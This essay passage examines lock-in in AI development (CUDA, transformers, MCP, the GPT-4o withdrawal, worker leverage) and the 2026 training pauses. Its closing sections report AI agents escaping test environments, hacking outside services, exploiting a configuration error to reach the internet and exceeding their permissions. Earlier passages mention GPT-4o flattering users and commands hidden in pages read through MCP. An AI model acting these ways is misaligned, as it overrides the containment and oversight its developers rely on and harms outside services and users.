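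Neural networks eventually succeeded on graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games and animation. Researchers began training them on GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. This is good evidence that unsuitable hardware held neural networks back, but it does not show that GPUs then helped a worse idea win. Hooker grants that it is hard to know how a rejected idea would have done on other hardware.

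In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, a set of tools for programming its GPUs to do general calculations. Nvidia supports CUDA only on its own chips, and programmers have since used it to write a great deal of AI software. This software outlasts the chips, and each new chip has to run it, much as each new railway wagon had to fit the existing track.

Google avoided this dependence by designing its own chips, called TPUs, and the software for them. Nvidia's chips still provide most of the world's AI computing power, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. But Epoch AI estimates that Google held more computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. A developer can therefore reach the frontier without relying on CUDA. Many AI researchers also write their programs in PyTorch or JAX, which can translate the same program for several makes of chip, although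 the fastest versions often need tuning by hand.

The cost of leaving CUDA matters less to a company that buys a lot of chips. Suppose a rival chip is 20 per cent cheaper, and moving the software to it costs $200 million. A developer that spends $10 billion on chips would save $2 billion and should switch, but a start-up that spends $10 million would save only $2 million and should stay.

Most AI computing power belongs to companies that could afford to switch. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. They also provided about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips between 2023 and 2025. They are few enough to organise a change together, as the railway companies of the American South did, and each is large enough to begin one alone. Lock-in to CUDA is therefore strong for small users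 but only moderate for the largest. Nvidia's market share overstates this lock-in, since some customers buy its chips just because they are good and available.

### The transformer and pretraining

Nearly all frontier language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer calculates how strongly each word in a text bears on the others, mostly by multiplying tables of numbers, which GPUs and TPUs do very well. Developers first train it on general text, a stage called pretraining.

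Designs that need other kinds of calculation are at a disadvantage. Hooker's example is the capsule network, which its inventors hoped would recognise objects from unfamiliar angles better than existing networks. It ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it repeatedly instead of writing one word at a time. If chip makers optimise for transformers, text diffusion may not get efficient hardware, even if it would be better in the long run.

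Researchers can also influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write software for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which would give manufacturers a market. Chip designers were already responding to researchers in 2020, when some added support for networks with many of their weights removed. But this support made an existing kind of network cheaper to run, so the designers could count on customers. Hooker reports that a new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, and made commercial sense only if its use would last more than three years. Under those conditions, a manufacturer has little reason to build for a network design that nobody uses yet.

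Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested whether researchers were exploring fewer ideas. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million that scientists had posted online, and used a program to group words that tended to appear in the same summaries. This gave 557 usable topics. They then measured how evenly the papers covered the topics, how different the topics were, and a combination of the two.

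Evenness and the combined measure rose strongly after 2012 but stopped rising in 2017. The difference between topics grew earlier, then also mostly levelled off. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other methods and again found that diversity stopped growing, and in some versions it fell. Their main result, that diversity stopped growing, is weaker than the narrowing in their title.

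Klinger and colleagues also found that papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. Companies concentrated on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and the hardware for it, and did less work on health, ethics and other AI methods. But when they compared 188 organisations and allowed for how much each had published, the difference between companies and other organisations was statistically clear in only five of eighteen versions of the analysis. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft, so company involvement cannot fully explain the narrowness.

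Newer measurements mostly suggest that AI research has narrowed, though they disagree about when this began. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts AI papers into 150 topics and finds that papers became more evenly spread across them until about 2012 and less evenly spread after that. It suggests that the rise of deep learning caused the change. Klinger and colleagues had found that research was still broadening between 2012 and 2017, which conflicts with this result, perhaps because the two studies define topics differently.

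*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) covers five publication venues from 2017 to 2025. At one venue specialising in language, papers on large language models rose from very few before 2022 to about 445 in 2025. Papers on machine translation, formerly the leading topic there, peaked around 2019. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that computer science papers are becoming more similar as the field concentrates on deep learning and generative AI, while the range of topics in physics and mathematics has hardly changed. But it also finds that much of the similarity between papers comes from their format.

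Between 2020 and 2025, researchers in this narrower field moved from improving model architecture towards reasoning, agents and safety, according to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026). This looks like closure in Pinch and Bijker's sense, since many researchers now take the basic design for granted and work on what to do with it.

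But agreement on a design does not prove lock-in, because researchers who were free to switch would also choose the same method if it were the best. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that scientists stay with familiar methods because they spent years learning them and because reviewers with the same training resist alternatives. That is plausible for AI researchers too. To show that it does harm, though, someone would have to identify a better method, as QWERTY's critics tried and failed to do with the Dvorak keyboard.

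The transformer is easier to replace than a railway gauge, because developers regularly train new models and can change part of the design each time without converting the old ones. In 2024 and 2025 AI21 Labs and Nvidia released language models in which components that need less computation replace most of the layers that compare words with one another. Neither was a frontier model, but they show that a developer can move away from the transformer in stages. Pretraining on large numbers of parallel chips is much harder to abandon, because the data centres, the software and most researchers' skills all suit it. A new design that keeps this approach could spread within a few years, but one that needed different chips would struggle to spread even if it were better.

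### The Model Context Protocol

A model needs a connection to other software before it can search a company's files or send an email. If five models each needed a separate connector for each of 200 tools, programmers would write 1,000 connectors. With a common protocol, they would need one for each model and one for each tool, or 205 in all. Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024.

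MCP has clear increasing returns, since each new tool that supports it makes it more useful to model developers, and each new model makes it more useful to toolmakers. Proser, in *The Linux Foundation Launches the Agentic AI Foundation*, reported over 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that make tools or data available through MCP, by December 2025.

Anthropic gave up ownership of MCP that month. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software, set up the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) to hold MCP and two related projects, one from OpenAI and one from the payments company Block. Its leading members include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In February 2026 it announced 97 new members, including Huawei and JPMorgan Chase, bringing the total to 146, according to Techzine's *Agentic AI Foundation, the home of MCP, grows to 146 members*. David Nalley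 of Amazon Web Services became chair of its governing board.

The change affected the protocol's ownership more than its daily management. MCP Directory's *MCP Foundation 2026*, a guide from an outside website, explains that the board decides on strategic investment, while the existing maintainers still decide on technical changes through the same process. Anyone may use and adapt the contributed code under an open licence. Anthropic therefore cannot start charging for MCP or withdraw it from a rival, although people who worked on it from the start still have a lot of influence over its design.

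Companies will probably keep using MCP for some time, because dropping it would cut them off from thousands of tools. But the lock-in is moderate. A toolmaker can support a second protocol alongside MCP, as some railways laid a third rail so that a track could carry trains of two gauges, and the largest users already belong to an organisation through which they could agree on a successor. MCP also weakens lock-in to particular models, because a customer who has connected its files and programs through MCP can keep many of those connections when it switches models.

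### Customers and the leading model

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led Epoch AI's index of language model capability for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). The Decoder reported that the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

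Frontier developers have not been able to rely on the self-reinforcing lead that Arthur's model describes. Rivals overtook GPT-4 even though it powered the best-known chatbot. Customers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and nobody can withdraw. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI.

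Turnover at the top of an index is only indirect evidence of whether customers are locked in. A developer that replaces its own leading model can add to turnover without any customer changing supplier. A company may also keep using a model that has fallen to third place because it still meets the company's needs. To measure lock-in directly, we would need to know how many customers change supplier when a better model appears, and how many already split their work among several suppliers.

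Someone who asks a chatbot occasional questions can switch by opening a rival's website, but a software company may have written its instructions, tests and working procedures around one model. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* calls this "software production lock-in", meaning that a company depends on the AI tools that make its software as well as on the finished programs. It extends Hooker's idea into a "software engineering lottery", in which a company's existing tools, skills and tests influence which new methods succeed there. Its evidence comes mainly from cloud computing, where incompatible interfaces have made it hard for customers to leave. The mechanism probably applies to AI too, but no measurement yet shows how difficult it makes switching.

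### Whether AI-written code makes switching cheaper

AI could reduce these costs by doing the rewriting. A coding agent can translate CUDA programs to run on another chip, or adapt a company's procedures to a new model. A supplier trying to win the customer has good reason to provide the agent and even pay for the work.

The saving depends on how much of the work is checking. Suppose a move takes 1,000 hours, with 600 spent rewriting code and 400 testing it. An agent that cuts the rewriting by 90 per cent reduces the total to 460 hours. If its code has more hidden faults and testing rises to 700 hours, the total is 760, and more than half of the saving is lost. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* cites field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks. The results varied a lot between experiments, and completing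 more tasks doesn't show that a large system can be moved safely. But agents now do far more than those assistants could, so AI-written code probably lowers switching costs, most of all where a company already has good automatic tests.

### Dependence on delegation

People can also get locked in to handing work over to AI, whichever model they use. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's payoff equation to users who accept AI output with little or no checking. If *n* people delegate in this way, each of them gets

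U(*n*) = P(*n*)/C + *rn*

where P is the quality of the result, C is the effort it costs, and *r* is the gain from each additional person who works the same way. Arthur's fixed starting value has become quality divided by effort. Quality falls as *n* rises, because errors spread and people lose the skill to notice them.

Suppose delegating takes an effort of 1 and gives a quality that starts at 10 and falls by 0.05 with each delegator. Checking everything takes an effort of 2 and always gives a quality of 10, so its payoff is 10 / 2 = 5. A delegator's payoff is quality divided by effort, plus *r* for each delegator. If *r* is 0.1, the first delegators get about 10. With 100 delegators, quality has halved to 5, but each gets 5 + 10 = 15, so nobody has a reason to go back to checking. If *r* is only 0.01, each of the 100 gets 5 + 1 = 6, and beyond 125 delegators a newcomer would do better to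 check. Delegation locks in when the gain from doing as others do outweighs the loss of quality per unit of effort.

Hila offers no data on these quantities, and the equation does not quite match his explanation, in which quality improves at first and then declines. Some evidence supports the assumption that people miss errors. In a controlled study by Perry and colleagues, which *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* also cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. But that study used an early assistant. If models make fewer mistakes as people come to rely on them, quality could rise with *n*, and the same lock-in would do much less harm.

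### Which locked-in choices matter for safety

Dependence on CUDA has little direct effect on safety, since a dangerous model would be just as dangerous running on a TPU. It mainly affects safety through model design, because it influences which alternative designs are practical for researchers to try.

Klinger and colleagues gave safety as one reason to keep those alternatives alive. They argued that deep-learning systems could fail in situations unlike their training data, or when someone deliberately misled them, and that a field with only one design would have nothing to fall back on. This argument does not require anyone to know which alternative is better. The drawback is that much safety research is specific to present models and might not carry over to new designs. For example, many present models write out their reasoning in words before they answer. Developers can check this text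 for signs of bad intentions, although it may not match what determined the answer. They could not do this with a new design that reasoned only in numbers.

MCP matters because it carries instructions and data between models and outside tools. An attacker can hide a command in a web page or document, and a model that reads it through a tool may carry it out. The first version of MCP let developers decide how a server should check who could use it. A revision in March 2025 added a standard method. This showed that the maintainers could correct a weakness after adoption had begun, but they would find it harder to change something that thousands of existing servers rely on.

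Weak lock-in among customers can help or harm safety, because they can quickly leave a developer whose models prove unsafe or one that delays a release for testing. Heavy delegation to AI is more worrying, because changing supplier doesn't restore people's skill at checking the work. Hila thinks institutions could prevent such delegation by requiring people to disclose their use of AI, record where their results came from and submit to audits. An employer that introduced these rules now would still have staff who know how to do the checking.

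## How users, workers and the public shape AI

Rules about AI use depend partly on what people take the technology to be. In 2023 the University of Michigan gave its students free access to GPT-4 and several other models. One programming course treated a chatbot as a study partner, which students could use to explain or debug code if they listed it in their homework. Introductory courses in the computer science department treated code from a chatbot as somebody else's work, and copying it as cheating. *Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (Padiyath, Viramontes Vargas and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 158 students in the study-partner course. How much they used the models was associated with the careers they expected and with how much they thought their classmates used them. The students all had the same access, so the models' abilities alone cannot explain the differences in use.

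In Pinch and Bijker's terms, chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) still have a lot of interpretive flexibility. The table lists six relevant social groups. Developers have more reason to listen to people they need, so the last column shows what each group can withhold.

| Group | What AI is to them | What they count as a fault | What they can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
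| Users of AI companions | A confidant with a steady character | A change of manner, or removal | Subscriptions |
| Programmers | A fast assistant, or a rival for their jobs | Hidden errors, unannounced changes | Their custom or, inside AI companies, their labour |
| Employers | A way to get more work done or to pay fewer people | Costly mistakes, legal liability | Large contracts |
| Artists and writers | A machine that learns from their work and competes with it | Training without consent, lower fees | New work |
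| Security officials | A source of national power | Refusals, leaks, unreliable suppliers | Government contracts and permits |
| Safety researchers | A system that nobody can yet fully control | Deceiving or flattering users | Expertise and approval |

Members of a group also disagree with one another, and one person can belong to several groups. The table leaves out people whom developers seldom hear from, a flaw Winner criticized in the method. Even so, it shows why a developer can't satisfy everyone with one model. For example, a warm manner that comforts a lonely user may look like manipulation to a safety researcher.

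### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model until 7 August 2025, when it switched to GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. According to TechBriefly (2025), the company wanted to simplify the choice of models for its 700 million weekly users. Thousands of them protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

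In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent described an attachment to GPT-4o, 13 per cent described relying on it for work, and 6 per cent described both. Someone who ran a creative business called the model's sudden removal a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about the hundreds of millions of users who posted nothing.

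Altman gave in within days, and Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported on 11 August that paying customers could use GPT-4o again. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called its removal "a miss", and OpenAI promised to give notice before removing older models.

Lai also looked at what led people to demand rights as well as grieve. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights 28 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent of other posts. Among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, the figure was 52 per cent. That last group contained only 31 posts, and complaining of a lost choice is already close to claiming a right to it. Still, the result suggests that a company that plans to withdraw a model would remove one cause of protest by leaving the old one available for a while.

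Restoring GPT-4o did not guarantee that users could keep using it. In September 2025 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. This figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

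The second protest, against the retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026, was larger than the first, but it failed. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that daily posting peaked around the retirement. OpenAI had given 15 days' notice, and the #keep4o movement issued a press release accusing it of breaking its promise of "plenty of notice". OpenAI let business customers keep GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, and programmers could still use an older version through its programming interface, but it did not restore the model to ordinary users.

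Since August, most customers had moved to newer models, and OpenAI could now offer a replacement it had adjusted in response to complaints. It had also given some warning this time. The protesters also had little to threaten OpenAI with. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's model. Some people may have left without saying so, but those who kept posting mostly wanted OpenAI to reverse its decision.

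Users therefore won about six months of access. Some of their other gains lasted longer. OpenAI says their complaints helped it improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to add settings for warmth, enthusiasm and tone. But it soon retired one of those improved models, removing GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March.

These settings addressed the model's manner, but some users had lost a particular companion. One wrote of a character he called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". A friendlier GPT-5.2 could not achieve closure for him, though it might for someone who had only found GPT-5 cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. That description fits this user better than it fits the creative business, which had built its working methods around the old model.

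Safety researchers objected instead that users' attachment to GPT-4o was itself a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model because it flattered users too much, and the company later listed less emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence against the model, which had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. The flattery was a real danger, but this argument would discount any protest by satisfied customers. To distinguish harmful attachment from justified satisfaction, researchers would need to know whether the model had left its users better or worse off.

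### BigScience and its multilingual model

Users can ask a company for a different model, but they rarely build one themselves. BigScience, a research collaboration that began in January 2021, tried to build one with public equipment. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, had been talking to the people who ran Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer with nearly 2,700 GPUs. They objected that private companies were training most large language models without oversight from other researchers or the people the models might harm.

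In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) describe how the project's values affected its work. The project named openness, inclusion and responsibility as aims in its request for computing time. Participants wrote an ethical charter and tried to decide by consensus. They recruited widely, and Akiki and colleagues traced contributions from 308 people living in 38 countries. Working groups chose the languages for the training data deliberately instead of taking those most plentiful on the web. The project assembled 1.6 terabytes of text and used it to train the language model BLOOM, which it released under a licence that restricted harmful uses.

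The supercomputer also limited the project, because the group had it only for a fixed period. Ideally, the group would have decided how to govern its data before looking for sources, and chosen its sources before preparing the text, but it had to do much of this at the same time. Wolf and several co-authors worked on the project, so their favourable account of it deserves some caution, but they had no obvious reason to invent this difficulty.

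BigScience shows that people with different values can build a different model. They changed the languages, the data, the licence and who took part, but not the scale. The project began soon after well-known criticism of making models ever larger, yet its organisers asked for enough computing power to match the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. They had good reason, since researchers could not study large models without having one. BLOOM, the model they built, never became a serious commercial rival to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a few months after BLOOM.

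### Belief in scaling

Most developers expect that training with more computing power and data will keep producing better models. If they act on this belief, they may help make it true, as chip makers did with Moore's law. Developers order more chips, suppliers build larger factories, and students learn the methods that employers want. The next large training run then becomes easier, while researchers with other ideas struggle to find money or suitable hardware.

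Part of the belief rests on measurements that do not depend on anyone's expectations. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error fell smoothly as they used more computing power. Ten times as much computing power reduced the error by roughly a tenth. But developers shared a mistaken belief about how to use that power, and for two years they built models that were too large for their data. An experiment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, corrected this belief in 2022. Researchers there trained a model a quarter of the size of an earlier one on more than four times as much text, with about the same computing power, and the smaller model did better.

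| Belief | Evidence that it is a technical fact | Evidence that expectations sustain it |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power reduces prediction error | Sceptics repeat the experiment and get the same result | The result appears only with methods that believers have spent years tuning |
| Scaling beats other routes to better models | Rival methods still lose when they get equal money, time and suitable chips | Rival methods catch up once they get the same support |
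| Somebody will build more powerful AI whatever others do | Developers keep going after their rivals have verifiably stopped | Developers slow down once they trust their rivals to do so |

The evidence for the first belief is strong. The second is harder to test because nobody has given a rival method comparable support. The third is mostly about other people. If every company expects its rivals to continue, each has a reason to continue too, so their expectations may prove correct even if they would all prefer to slow down.

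Expectations can also change what people learn. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call one such process "anticipatory disinvestment". If students expect AI to translate documents, fewer train as translators. Employers then have fewer translators to hire and more reason to use AI, even if it is not yet as good. A researcher could test for this by checking whether enrolment in translation courses fell before AI systems could do the work.

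### What workers have done

Employees of AI companies are well placed to challenge the belief that development must continue, because the companies need their skills. In July 2026 they published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that more than 1,100 employees had signed by its launch. Signatories had to prove where they worked, for example by using a company email address. Wu notes that one signatory was an OpenAI researcher known online as roon, who had earlier called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

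OpenAI's training pauses in August and September followed safety incidents, though the letter may have made them easier to justify inside the company. To show that the letter had a larger effect, we would need evidence that managers had planned to continue training and changed their minds because of their staff. Signing a letter also doesn't withhold any work from the company. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and about a dozen went further and resigned. Google said that it would not renew its contract, but other large technology companies later took part in the project.

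Film and television writers obtained firmer limits. Members of the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won contract terms on its use. Under the contract, an AI system is not a writer and its output does not count as literary material, so a studio cannot give a writer an AI-generated draft and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite. A studio must also tell writers when it gives them AI-generated text, and it cannot require them to use AI.

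In effect, the writers turned their view of what AI is into a rule that studios had to follow. But the contract covered only the companies that signed it, lasted three years, and did not settle whether a studio could train AI on its writers' scripts. Other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt the data used to train it. Jedlička accepts that protests so far are too small to stop AI from spreading.

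### Whether people will keep their leverage

Jedlička nevertheless thinks such protests could grow, which is central to his criticism of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, in which people lose influence step by step. He argues that these scenarios leave out how people interpret events, mobilise and come into conflict. People respond to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. If a company dismisses staff because of bad management but the public blames AI, the dismissals can still produce a movement against AI.

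To mobilise, people also need organisers, money and a shared idea of who is responsible. Jedlička imagines one camp of people whose jobs and investments depend on AI, opposed by another of people who have lost work or independence because of it. He compares the second camp with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and with farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Those revolts often had only short-lived effects. But many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

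He calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity", meaning a break in social life that people cause because they expect very advanced AI. It could happen before such AI exists, and could even prevent such AI from being built. A forecast that AI will take over might then turn out to be wrong because it alarmed people enough to stop the takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues say little about how a resistance movement might form or win, but they argue that people will have less power to resist as others need them less. Strikes and boycotts have power today because labour receives about 60 per cent of American national income and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI does most of the work, both weaken together, because most people get their spending money from their jobs.

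AI could weaken strikes by letting employers hold out for longer. Suppose that accepting a union's demands would cost an employer £40 million, and that a strike costs it £5 million a week. After eight weeks, holding out has cost as much as giving in. If AI can do 80 per cent of the strikers' work, the strike costs only £1 million a week, and the employer can hold out for 40 weeks. Few strikers could go that long without pay, however angry or well organised they were.

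Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments, which need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and obey the law voluntarily. They note that states funded by oil revenue have less need to listen to their people. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers might be in a similar position. It could also use AI to predict unrest and to replace police officers and officials who might refuse an order. If it paid everyone an income out of the taxes on AI, citizens would be better off, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their cooperation.

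This is a strong answer to the objection that people will fight back, but it assumes they will wait too long. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. In that model, people have the most bargaining power while they are prospering and have the least reason to use it. The Hollywood writers are a counterexample. They went on strike when AI could barely write a usable script, because of what they expected it to do later.

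The GPT-4o protest complicates both arguments. Thousands of people organised quickly and made a large company reverse a decision, as Jedlička would expect. But many of them were defending their reliance on an AI system, and Kulveit and colleagues regard growing reliance of this kind as one way people lose influence. Jedlička also allows for such attachment, and thinks it could lead people to join those who defend AI.

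The two positions also imply different predictions about workers, which researchers could check before the outcome is obvious. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of national income and how many major business decisions AI systems make. Researchers could also record how much of their normal work employers can keep going during a strike. If employers can keep more of it going while unions win fewer limits on AI, workers are losing leverage, even if more of them are protesting.

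## What the AI pauses of 2026 show about single decisions

Staff and customers can press an AI company to slow down, but its leaders can order a training run to stop. OpenAI's leaders did this in the summer of 2026 and again in September, and Anthropic's leaders delayed the start of a run in November. These decisions are the closest real parallels so far to the committee vote in *AI 2027*, so they help test whether a single decision can redirect frontier AI.

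### What to expect from a pause

| Account | Length | Trigger | Rivals | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological momentum | Short, because chips, staff and contracts cost money while they stand idle | A fault that threatens further growth | They keep building | Repairs that let the company carry on |
| Social shaping | Until the groups that object regard their problem as solved | A dispute over what counts as a fault | They change too, if the same groups have power over them | A new idea of what an acceptable model is |
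| Path dependence | Shorter if the company's lead is small | Possibly a minor accident | They win its customers where switching is cheap | None, unless the pause settles which design or company gets ahead |
| Decisive choices | As long as the leaders want | The leaders' own judgement, even without an incident | They follow, or cannot replace what the company holds back | A different course for the company or the industry |

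Nobody wrote these expectations down before the pauses, and most of them are consistent with more than one outcome. The length of a pause is a weak test, because leaders who were free to stop for a year might need only two weeks. Lasting change is a better test, because a decisive choice produces it by definition.

### The pauses in order

OpenAI began with a small pause, suspending internal access to a model trained for long tasks because limited use had exposed kinds of failure that its pre-release tests missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute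 code or use tools to reach the internet. It then reviewed the work job by job to decide what could safely resume.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, its next major model, might have "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in the company's safety rules. It tightened security for work on Astra and slowed the model's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such a risk.

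OpenAI made the main announcement on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Sam Altman added that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the delay would affect later ones.

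OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. By then it had concluded that Astra was Critical, but that the safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra on 3 September, six days after the restart. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

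Anthropic made narrower pauses that summer. It said in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. He added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about how dangerous models might behave.

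OpenAI's wider pause began around 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, then had teams of its agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, with the models cut off from the internet. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a separate review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

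OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. In a November document, OpenAI described this as a delay to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, so its customers had waited at most seven weeks longer than planned for a new version.

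Anthropic announced the longest delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment, which means getting the model to behave as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

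UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continued and would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic was holding back general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

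In early December, OpenAI was therefore training frontier models again and selling a new one, while Anthropic's delay was due to last until at least January.

### Rivals and the pace of progress

Rivals kept releasing models while OpenAI waited. Reuters reported the launch of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's wider pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases are weak evidence of substitution, because companies spend months preparing a model and would probably have released these anyway. A release that a rival had brought forward, or customers who left OpenAI during the wait, would be better evidence.

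NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself said the September pause had a "real competitive cost". But a company can fall behind by losing research time even if it keeps all its customers.

Epoch AI's index of model capability shows no slowdown up to Astra's release. In data to 1 September, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Astra scored 167, which was 17 points more than GPT-5 had scored thirteen months earlier, a slightly faster rise than the trend. But much of the work on Astra came before the pauses, and such short delays would barely affect the index. At 14 points a year, a two-week delay amounts to about half a point and a six-week delay to about 1.6 points. For comparison, Epoch AI's tables differ by 0.4 points on the score of one older model.

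Research inside Anthropic seems to have sped up. After studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, a six-week delay means losing as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

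### Scoring the predictions

| Test | What happened | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Length | OpenAI stopped different parts of its work for between 11 days and several weeks, and Anthropic planned a delay of at least six weeks | Momentum, weakly |
| Trigger | OpenAI acted after incidents and a warning about Astra, Anthropic without an incident of its own at that time | Momentum at OpenAI, decisive choices at Anthropic |
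| Rivals | They kept releasing models, and nobody organised a common pause | Momentum and path dependence, weakly |
| Lasting change | OpenAI added monitoring and security, then went on building stronger models of the same kind | Momentum, fairly strongly so far |

OpenAI treated containment much as Hughes's engineers treated a reverse salient. Its models had become better at hacking than its research environments were at holding them, so the company moved people and computing power to the lagging component, repaired it and returned to the larger runs. It also kept expanding, and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* reports in the same newsletter that the company had joined an Ohio data-centre project of about 8 gigawatts. The pauses do not show how long OpenAI would let expensive equipment stand idle, because it could use the chips for smaller experiments or to serve customers.

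Social shaping explains more about the shelved release. A model that solves more problems but exceeds its permissions could look like a better product to a programmer and a worse one to a safety researcher. OpenAI took the safety researcher's view. It kept the model's general design, so the dispute changed the standard for release more than the technology.

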